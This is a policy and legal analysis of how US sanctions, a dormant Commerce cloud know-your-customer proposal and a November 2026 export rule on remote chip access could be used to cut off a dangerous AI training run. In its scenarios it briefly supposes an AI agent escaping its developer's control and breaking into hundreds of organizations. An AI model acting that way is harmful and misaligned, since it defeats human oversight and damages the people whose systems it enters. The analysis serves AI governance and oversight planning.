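The first person the United States listed under the ICC order was Karim Khan, the court's British prosecutor, who had sought arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. The listing was public by February 13, 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control*, 2025). In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court (Techzine, *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*).

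These statements do not necessarily conflict, because Khan could have lost his account while everyone else at the court kept theirs. Microsoft acknowledged to the Danish press that it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, but it did not say who had disconnected him. A Microsoft executive later told a British parliamentary committee that the court, "not Microsoft", had made the decision, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company then had to correct that testimony. According to Chavez's *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), the correction followed reporting that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely.

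The law gave Microsoft good reason to stop serving Khan, since his mailbox was a service for a listed person. If Microsoft also threatened the rest of the court, as reported, it went further than the law clearly required, because the court was not on the list at the time. Microsoft's lawyers might answer that the court held the contract and would have been passing Microsoft's services on to Khan if it kept his account open. But Microsoft could presumably have disabled his mailbox itself.

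On October 9, 2026, the United States listed the ICC as a whole. This time OFAC issued a general license with no end date for telecommunications, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. Another license covers rent, salaries and other running costs, but only until April 7, 2027. The court can therefore keep its American cloud provider despite the sanctions. The licenses do not cover officials who are listed individually, so the same provider still can't serve Khan.

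### Nayara Energy and other cases of caution

In the Nayara case, Microsoft cut off a customer in India, which had not joined the sanctions. The EU sanctioned Nayara, which runs a major refinery in Gujarat, on July 18, 2025, because of its ties to Rosneft. Four days later, Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. The company moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Nayara said that it had paid for its licenses in full, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff. It accused Microsoft of relying solely on its own interpretation of EU sanctions.

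Microsoft restored the service on July 30, eight days after the cutoff, and said it was in discussions with the EU about keeping it running. Nayara's suit ended without a ruling on whether EU law had required Microsoft to act. EU sanctions do not ordinarily bind an American company or its Indian subsidiary for business done entirely outside the EU. They could apply if a European subsidiary or staff in Europe helped to provide the service, but Microsoft gave no detailed public explanation. The quick restoration suggests that Microsoft had more choice than the cutoff implied, since the suit was the only visible pressure on it to reconsider.

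A more complete shutdown followed the US listing of Autistici/Inventati, an Italian volunteer collective that hosted email and websites for activists. The United States designated it as a terrorist organization on August 26, 2026. The Treasury Department said that it served violent left-wing groups, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The collective rejected the accusations in its *Press Release* (2026). It had 16,000 email accounts by the US government's count. Two days after the listing, the American nonprofit that manages the .org domain suspended the group's web address, and the group's Italian bank suspended its account, according to The Record's *Autistici Inventati shuts down after US terrorist designation*. The collective soon announced that it was closing, although nobody had switched off its servers.

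The Jerusalem Post reported that the domain registry said the law required the suspension. IO+'s *Trump's long arm* (2026) disagrees, because OFAC had given companies until September 25 to wind down their dealings. But OFAC's *General License No. 36* (2026) covered only transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary to the wind down", and keeping a website reachable for another month may not qualify. The registry had little reason to take the risk, since it could face a penalty for stopping too late and OFAC does not punish anyone for acting early.

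Providers had also cut back in Russia well before the June 2024 ban. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and Amazon and Google stopped accepting new cloud customers there, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026). An official can therefore expect providers to obey a designation quickly, and perhaps to go beyond it. But she can't easily control how far they go, and a cautious provider might also drop the developer's suppliers or a hospital that uses the developer's software.

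### A foreign developer and an American one

Suppose a developer in Singapore, with foreign owners and staff, is training a dangerous model on chips it rents from an American provider. The president declares an emergency over the model and names the developer in an annex to the order. The provider must stop the run that evening, and every other American provider must refuse the developer's business. This generally holds even if the chips are in Malaysia, because the sanctions bind American companies and their branches abroad. If a separate Malaysian subsidiary owns the chips, the sanctions may not bind it directly, but it can hardly operate the chips without software, payments or staff from its American parent.

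Foreign providers have reasons to comply too. According to the National Law Review, they can be liable if they cause an American to violate sanctions, for instance by taking payment through a US bank, and the United States may sanction them for supporting a listed person. These risks might not deter a Chinese provider with its own chips and no American business. Designating the developer would stop its harmless work along with the dangerous run, unless OFAC licensed the harmless work.

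Now suppose the developer is American, has American owners and rents its chips in Ohio. The official can't easily find a threat from abroad or a foreign interest in the developer's property. A standing emergency order on malicious cyber activity wouldn't cover the developer, because a June 2025 amendment limited its sanctions to foreign persons. She could sanction a foreign hacker who had taken control of the model, and the provider would have to close the hacker's accounts, but the developer could keep training.

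Few of the leading American developers are wholly American in this sense. OpenAI has investors from Japan and Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic has investors from Singapore and Qatar. The government might argue that these stakes give foreigners an interest in the developers' property. It won a similar argument in *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), when an appeals court let it freeze an Illinois charity's assets because the money was for people abroad. But that charity was accused of financing foreign terrorism, and a danger that began in the United States would not become foreign just because the developer had a minority investor from abroad.

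The American developer would also have constitutional protections that a foreign company with no U.S. presence generally lacks. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), an appeals court held that OFAC had needed a warrant to freeze the assets of a charity in Oregon and had failed to give the charity adequate notice of the reasons. A careful government lawyer would probably advise the official to look for another statute.

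### European fears of an American kill switch

America's allies worry about the same power that makes sanctions useful against a foreign developer, because their governments and companies also rent computing from American companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Cybernews. Chavez reports that the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in June 2026 that she wanted to ensure "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The ICC has already replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product.

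Microsoft had tried to calm these fears in April 2025 with its European digital commitments. It promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it lost. Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any contract that conflicts with it. Microsoft would have to obey while it sued, unless a judge suspended the order. The promise also seems to have been written for a general shutdown, and it is unclear whether it covers the listing of a single customer, such as Khan.

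American diplomats have tried to calm the same fears. On July 16, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent them a cable on how to rebut talk of a kill switch, a month after the US government had made Anthropic withdraw foreigners' access to its best models. The cable read, "There is no government 'magic button'," according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio on AI tech 'kill switch' talk*. No single control turns off American technology abroad, but a sanctions designation can have much the same effect on a particular customer. Three months after the cable, the State Department announced the ICC listing with a promise of "crippling its ability to operate".

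The cloud license for the ICC suggests that the administration took the European reaction seriously. Peter Harrell, a sanctions specialist at Georgetown University, read it as an attempt to avoid giving Europe's digital-sovereignty movement more arguments, according to Cybernews. Chavez wants Washington to go further and commit to rules for cutting off allies. The rules would require it to state its reasons and give notice in ordinary cases, with a faster process for emergencies. He would eventually put them in a statute, because a president can drop a promise overnight and still have the power to impose sanctions.

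Some European governments would prefer to make the cutoff illegal under European law. Belgium has called for EU measures to block the ICC sanctions, the National Law Review reports. An existing EU blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. If the EU extended it to the ICC sanctions, an American provider's European subsidiary could face a US penalty for serving the court and a European penalty for cutting it off.

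## The US know-your-customer rule proposed for cloud providers

A cloud provider can obey a sanctions order only if it knows which of its customers are sanctioned or owned by someone who is. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to check who their customers are and who owns them, but US law puts no similar general duty on companies that rent out computing. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring these companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The proposal would also let the department order providers to close or restrict particular foreign accounts, using powers called "special measures". Commerce has not finalized the rule, so neither part is in force.

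### Two executive orders and a dormant proposal

According to the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks, then moving to new ones and destroying the evidence before investigators could trace them. President Trump signed the order under IEEPA on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien (2021), said it closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules, but Commerce took three years. It asked for early comments in September 2021. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls on civilian technology, published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024.

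President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It told Commerce to make American providers report when a foreign person rented computing to train a large AI model that could help hackers, and to make the providers' foreign resellers verify their own customers. Commerce combined the requirements of both orders in one proposal.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis Commerce had cited for the proposal's training-run reports and its rules on foreign resellers. Commerce could perhaps rebuild some of the reseller rules on Order 13984, which covers foreign "sub-lessees" as well as lessees but does not mention AI. The revocation also ended a separate requirement that American developers tell the government about their largest models.

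Order 13984 remains in force, and a March 2026 White House notice listed it among the steps taken against the continuing emergency over foreign hacking. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classed the proposal as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn it since, so it is probably best described as dormant. Another Commerce rule has superseded part of the proposal abroad. Exporters of AI chips are now expected to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

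### Which companies would have to check their customers

The 2024 proposal would apply to American companies that offer infrastructure as a service, including those that only resell another company's machines. The definition covers services that let customers run software they choose on hardware they mostly do not control, whether they share a machine or have all of it, so a rented cluster of AI chips would count. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the definition includes managed data centers where the provider hosts computers dedicated to a single client.

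Under colocation, however, the customer controls the hardware, so the data-center operator would probably have no duties. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines housed in a third company's building. The American company must report the training run, but the example lists no duty for the building's owner. The operator in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, who alone could cut off the rogue agent, would likewise have had nothing to check or report.

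Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would also be exempt, but a provider could do business with foreign resellers only if they ran identity checks of the same standard. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to fix a problem would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These requirements might have exposed a reseller such as Funnull.

### What they would collect

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each access. A company would have to say where it was incorporated and name its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who own at least 25% of it or substantially control it. The provider could choose how to verify this information, as long as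 it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have to decide in advance when to restrict or close an account it could not verify, and keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

The 25% threshold does not fully match sanctions law. If three sanctioned people each own 20% of a developer, the sanctions cover the developer because the three together own 60%, but a provider's records might name none of them. The records would have named both of the 33% owners of Aeza, the Russian hosting company.

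Providers would send Commerce a yearly certificate that described their checks, listed their foreign resellers and counted the foreign accounts they had failed to verify. Commerce would not receive a list of customers, so an official who wanted to know who was renting a particular cluster would still have to ask the provider. The provider might not have full records either, since Commerce could exempt a company from the identity checks if it had a good program for preventing abuse.

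### Reports of large training runs

The exception was large training runs by foreign customers, which a provider would have had to report to Commerce, naming the customer, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about the run. A provider that deliberately avoided finding out would have counted as knowing. A foreign reseller would have had the same 15 days to tell the provider, which would then have had to tell Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.

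The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, the type of chip, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model. An official could have used these figures to estimate how much of a run was left. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits. In another, a run becomes reportable partway through because early results show that the model will be more capable than planned.

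Commerce left the size of a reportable model to a later rule. Order 14110 had set a temporary threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. About 50,000 H100s would reach that peak, at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 35% of peak would pass 10²⁶ operations on its seventeenth day. The proposal would not have required providers to wait for approval, so training could have started before the report arrived. Running a finished model would not have triggered a report.

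A provider that kept no identification program, failed to file a report or ignored a special measure would face the same maximum penalties as for breaking sanctions. It would have 30 days to contest a civil penalty, and the Secretary of Commerce would then have 30 days to decide. Penalties on this timetable might make a provider prepare properly, but they would not stop a computing run already under way.

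### Special measures

Only the proposal's special measures would let the government cut anyone off. One would let Commerce forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for foreign persons located in a particular jurisdiction, or set conditions on those accounts. The other applies to a particular foreign person, such as a company.

The power to set conditions could be very useful in an AI crisis, because the proposal does not limit what the conditions may be. Commerce could presumably let a developer in Singapore keep its stored checkpoints and email while forbidding it to use more than a hundred chips. Under sanctions, officials would have to license the storage and the email as separate exceptions. Banning a whole jurisdiction would be far cruder, since it would also cut off that country's hospitals and banks.

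To act against a foreign company, the Secretary needs reasonable grounds to conclude that it has "established a pattern of conduct" of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them to others who use them that way. To act against a jurisdiction, the Secretary needs grounds to conclude that a significant number of foreign persons there do either.

Malicious cyber activity means unauthorized attempts to compromise computers, networks or the data on them. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. A developer whose first training run alarmed its own engineers would have no pattern of conduct. Even break-ins by an AI agent at hundreds of organizations might not be enough if the developer had lost control of the agent, because the developer would have rented the chips for an ordinary business purpose and the agent would have done the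 hacking. Government lawyers could argue that a developer that kept renting the chips after learning of the break-ins was obtaining the service for malicious cyber activity. They might win, but the order was clearly written with human hackers in mind.

For a foreign company, the Secretary would also have to weigh factors such as how much legitimate business depends on its services and whether a milder step would be enough. For a jurisdiction, the factors include whether it has a legal assistance treaty with the United States. In choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider the cost to American providers, the harm to legitimate customers and the effect on national security. The order requires the Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would then issue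 an unclassified written determination and notify two congressional committees within ten days. A measure would last up to 365 days unless Commerce published an extension.

Commerce cannot use these powers yet. Order 13984 forbids any special measure until 180 days after Commerce issues final identity rules, and Commerce has not issued any.

It is unclear when a provider would then have to act, because the proposal contradicts itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the introduction that a determination takes effect 30 days after publication. Under one paragraph of the proposed rule, the measure applies as soon as the Secretary issues the determination, but under another, no provider has to act until 180 days later. The 180-day delay looks like a mistaken copy of the waiting period in the order, which runs only once, starting when the final identity rules are issued. If Commerce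 kept the delay, a dangerous customer would have half a year's notice to move its work elsewhere.

If Commerce had corrected the text and the waiting period had passed, the special measures could probably work within a day against a hacking group that officials had been watching for months. The officials could already have drafted the findings and briefed the other agencies, and neither the order nor the proposal requires a hearing first. The measures almost certainly could not work that quickly against a developer that nobody had heard of until that day, because officials would have to assemble evidence of a pattern and the intelligence agencies would have to agree on what an unclassified document could reveal.

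The president could speed things up by amending Order 13984 that evening. But a president willing to sign an emergency order could simply name the developer in a sanctions order.

The special measures might have a quick effect even with a slow timetable, because a cloud provider might act on a determination against one of its customers before the effective date. The measures closely resemble a banking-law power that lets the Treasury restrict a foreign bank's accounts in the United States if it finds the bank to be of "primary money laundering concern". In February 2018, the Treasury merely proposed such a restriction on ABLV, a large Latvian bank. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and less than two weeks later the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail.

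### Egan and Heim's compute threshold

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had proposed a different KYC scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to cover only the most advanced AI development, and would adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones.

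Egan and Heim thought this would warn the government of sudden advances in AI and close a gap in export controls, which restricted the sale of chips but not their rental. They also argued that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can limit a customer's use and suspend its access at any time. The government would still need a legal power to order the suspension.

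The 2024 proposal would require providers to identify every foreign customer, even someone renting one small server, and would use a compute threshold only for the training reports. Egan and Heim's approach seems better suited to AI, since a provider could check a few dozen very large customers much more thoroughly than a million small ones. Heavy compute use is also a reason to check customers from any country. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to check American customers too.

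A customer could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its work between providers. That would be awkward when training a large model but easy when running copies of a finished one.

### Objections from industry and privacy advocates

Commerce received 21 comments on its early request for comment in 2021, some of which said that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers would get around them. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not really rebut this. Its proposed rule would let providers fit their checks to the risks they face, and it asked whether it should require particular methods. The objection is weaker for AI training than for hacking, because a stolen credit card may be enough to rent a server for an afternoon, but renting 50,000 chips requires contracts and a large, traceable payment.

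Commenters also worried about the cost of compliance, and some warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based abroad. Commerce responded with the exemptions and the requirement to consider American competitiveness before imposing a special measure. Other commenters opposed any exemptions, saying they were contrary to the intent of Order 13984.

The privacy objections concerned how the checks would fit with European and Californian data-protection laws. Commerce answered that those laws either did not protect the information or allowed its collection in these circumstances. Commerce dropped the national identification numbers listed in Order 13984 because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to collect, and it told providers to restrict access to the records. But providers would still have to ask American customers enough to establish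 that they were American. Providers would also hold logs of when and from where each foreign customer had used their account, which would be valuable to a repressive government or a thief.

For the AI reports, hosting and cloud companies asked, in the i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), to be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. The request is reasonable in one respect, because a provider generally cannot see what its customer is training, but a developer with something to hide would sign a false certificate. The provider could at least compare the certificate with its billing records, which might show that a customer claiming to train a small model was paying for 100,000 chips.

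### What a name is worth in a crisis

If the rule were in force, the information it requires could save hours when an official needed to stop a foreign developer's run. The official could call the person whose name and telephone number the provider had to give Commerce, although that person manages identity checks and may not know how to stop a cluster. The provider would have the customer's verified name and contact details, so someone could ask the developer's engineers to save a checkpoint and end the run. The ownership records would help the official's lawyers decide whether sanctions were available.

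The proposed rule would no longer apply once the provider had established that the developer was American and had American owners. The official would then have no verified records under the rule, no training report and no special measure to use.

Identifying a customer also does not reveal what the customer is using the chips for. The provider would know that a particular company in Singapore was using 60,000 chips, but not whether it was training a new model, answering customers' questions or running an agent that had escaped its developer's control. If the company had several jobs on those chips, its verified name would not be enough to determine which one to stop.

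## The US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that requires data centers outside the United States to get a license before they rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule is in force, unlike the customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024. For years before it, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American AI chip could rent one in another country. US export law regulates goods, software and technology, and BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, which was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the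 user".

### How renting escaped the chip controls

BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and branches. The 2023 rule required a license for chips sent anywhere in the world if they were "to or for" a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The rule did not specify whether a chip in somebody else's data center was "for" the Chinese company that rented it.

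Many companies assumed that it was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centers there rented computing to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that one of the companies renting out computing this way was Megaspeed, a Singapore provider suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

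BIS first tried to supervise foreign data centers through a voluntary program. From October 2024, an operator that passed a review could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS could ask the operator for detailed information about its customers and security, and the host government had to give assurances.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country. It also limited how approved data centers could use their chips. An approved operator needed permission to train the most advanced models outside a list of favored countries, or to rent raw machines for such training to companies based outside them. It could fine-tune one of these models (train it further for a particular purpose)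 using up to 25% of the operations used in the original training. These conditions would have been unusually useful in an AI crisis because they applied to particular workloads. But in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress considered closing the gap through legislation. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips as well as shipments of them. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026). WilmerHale reported that the bill had still not become law as of November 18. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

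BIS issued the rule without waiting for the Senate. It said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so it may still change the details, but companies must comply in the meantime.

### What the rule requires

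BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. The section requires a license to export advanced AI chips or servers containing them, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applies only when the party making the transfer knows that the chips are destined for a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power.

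A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews license applications case by case. American companies' data centers abroad need licenses too.

The rule also covers some customers from other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says that computing is "for" a restricted company if the customer is training models on that company's behalf or supplying models to it. A data-center operator renting 5,000 chips to a Japanese developer might therefore need a license if the developer supplied its model to a Chinese carmaker. The operator would have to ask what the developer does with its models as well as who owns the developer.

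"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. Under the new rule, the seller must find out how the foreign data center's operator checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The National Law Review calls this due diligence "two layers deep". If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

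These checks cover ownership stakes of any size, whereas the 2024 proposal would have recorded only owners of at least 25%. A small Chinese stake in a Korean customer would not by itself make the customer a restricted company, but the seller would be expected to know about it.

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

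The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or posts to users of online stores and social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose and must not generate new content. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

This exception depends on the workload, which a cloud provider usually cannot see. A Chinese social media company could rent a large cluster for recommendations and use it at night to train a language model. The provider might have only the customer's assurance that this was not happening.

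A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

### Twelve million TPP

BIS calculates a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's figures:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bits per number

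The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and each addition as a separate operation. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion multiply-add steps per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes only 334. Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72, so a customer can rent four full racks (288 chips) without crossing the threshold, but not five (360 chips).

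A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of AI training. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review, and 758 H100s in ordinary servers draw about one megawatt. Running at 35% of their peak, the 758 chips would need about six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under President Biden's 2023 order.

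The threshold is still far too high to cover a single copy of a trained model, which can run on a few chips. A Chinese customer could rent 700 H100s in Japan to run a dangerous agent, and the data center might not need a license under section 744.24.

The threshold apparently applies to the total computing that restricted companies use, whether one company uses it all or several share it. A data center renting 300 H100s to each of three Chinese customers would provide about 14,200,000 TPP and need a license, although no customer crosses the threshold alone. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how BIS adds up the capacity, and that operators consider keeping restricted customers on separate systems.

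### When a lawful data center comes to need a license

A data center can need a license even if it receives no new chips. For example, an operator in Japan might have 2,000 H100s and rent 1,300 to a Korean bank and 700 to a company in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen company would then have access to about 11,100,000 TPP. Renting it another 60 chips would raise its total to just over 12,000,000, so the operator would need to get a license before agreeing.

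BIS explains that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale points out that this applies to whoever holds the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. According to the National Law Review, a supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS authorization.

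The operator could also need a license because of something its customer does. If a Chinese group bought the Korean bank, all 2,000 chips would be serving restricted companies. The bank might also start training a model for a Chinese partner, and the operator might never find out unless its contract required the bank to tell it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need.

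Without a license, the operator would have to cut the restricted companies back to 757 H100s or fewer. It could keep serving everyone else, and the restricted companies could choose which jobs to run on the remaining chips. The rule therefore limits how much computing they get without requiring the operator to stop any particular training run.

If the operator carried on regardless, it would risk roughly the same civil penalties as for breaking sanctions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). Its suppliers would need licenses to send it additional advanced chips, even chips meant for an unrestricted customer. The export regulations also forbid people to use or service an item they know was involved in a violation, so the operator might need BIS's permission before renting the same chips to someone else.

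### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing to restricted companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Tom's Hardware described this as time to apply, but the law firms read the rule as requiring the license itself by then. If the law firms are right, an operator whose application was still pending at BIS would have to reduce its service or take a legal risk. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule says that operators who continue without a license will "face future export restrictions".

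The rule does not make clear which services get the 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant" here, although the term seems to mean the same 12,000,000 TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also finds the scope of the transition unclear and advises companies to prepare for interruptions to their services.

BIS also claims that some of these services were illegal even before the new rule. In its view, chips have counted as being "for" a Chinese company since 2023 if the company bought them through somebody else or remotely used more than half of a data center's computing. On this reading, a Chinese company renting 60 of the 100 chips in a small data center could have needed a license, even though 60 chips is far below the new threshold. BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves.

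The National Law Review treats this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS can argue that the words "for an entity" were always broad enough to cover those deployments. But it had told cloud providers for years that renting out computing was not subject to its rules, and a provider that relied on that advice would have good reason to object to a penalty. BIS's claims also mean that operators applying for a license now could give it evidence that they had broken the law.

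### Whether the statute allows it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its main powers. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), a BIS notice about a different rule, summarizes them. Section 1753 of the act lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. Section 1754 lets it list foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and restrict transfers to them. BIS may also take necessary steps that the law does not prohibit.

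BIS maintains that the new rule restricts what happens to the chips. Export law has long stopped companies from selling ordinary goods for dangerous uses, such as building missiles. BIS's regulations also define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. If an operator starts using its chips to serve a Chinese developer, BIS can argue that their end use has changed, even if the chips have not moved.

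The law firm WilmerHale doubts that the statute gives BIS this much power. It says BIS appears to be regulating a service, provided by foreign companies, that BIS's own guidance had placed outside the export regulations. It adds that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new statute for this power. WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licenses for existing services would lift.

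BIS's support for the bill is weaker evidence than it may seem, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have. The old guidance is harder to reconcile with the new rule. BIS could say that the guidance concerned whether the customer received an export, whereas the new rule concerns the provider's use of the chips. That distinction is reasonable, but in practice the rule reverses what cloud providers had understood.

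BIS has a stronger case when someone ships new chips. It can surely refuse to license a sale because of the customers the data center will serve, and carrying out its threat of "future export restrictions" would take little more authority than that. Its case is much weaker against a foreign operator that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has only changed who rents them. This second situation matters most for a cutoff because the machines are already running.

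A court would not have to accept BIS's interpretation. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agency decisions. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or raise the objection as a defense after BIS accused it of breaking the rule. Companies that depend on BIS for their next shipment of chips may prefer to comply, so BIS could benefit from the rule for years before a court decides whether it is valid.

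### Customer conditions on chips sold to China

While BIS was restricting rentals abroad, it was also willing to license some chip sales to China. Under a January 2026 rule, it reviews applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. BIS (2026) requires the recipient to show that it has sufficient security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance. Introl also lists strict customer checks and a volume limit as conditions.

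A Chinese company could therefore apply to have H200s shipped to Shanghai, while a data center in Japan might need a license to rent the same chips to that company. Both rules leave the decision to BIS, so they conflict less than they seem to, but BIS's control afterwards is very different. Once the chips are in Shanghai, BIS must rely largely on the Chinese recipient to follow the security procedures it promised. A data center in Japan operates under a government friendly to the United States, probably wants more American chips, and must keep checking its customers because a change of use may require a license.

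The January conditions could help keep chips away from unauthorized users, but they don't let American officials stop a dangerous computing job in Shanghai. The AI Diffusion Rule's abandoned conditions for approved data centers were more relevant, because an operator that trained a prohibited model would have broken them regardless of who owned the chips.

### The rule in an AI emergency

The rule might help an official stop a Chinese developer's training run in Malaysia, depending on the date and whether the operator had any required license. If the developer was an existing customer still within the 90 days, the rule would not require the data center to stop the run immediately. If the operator needed a license and did not have one, the official could warn it that it was already breaking the law, and a cautious operator might then suspend the service at once.

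The official would be in the best position if BIS had licensed the service, because the export regulations let BIS suspend a license without notice. The operator would then have to cut the developer's access down to the threshold or risk a violation. The developer could keep up to 757 H100s, but the cut would cripple a run that had been using 20,000. The operator might dispute BIS's authority over chips already in Malaysia, but it would have to decide quickly whether to risk its future chip supply over one customer.

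If the operator refused, BIS could not send anyone to shut down the machines and would need help from the Malaysian government. BIS says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing, but those measures would take far longer than an evening.

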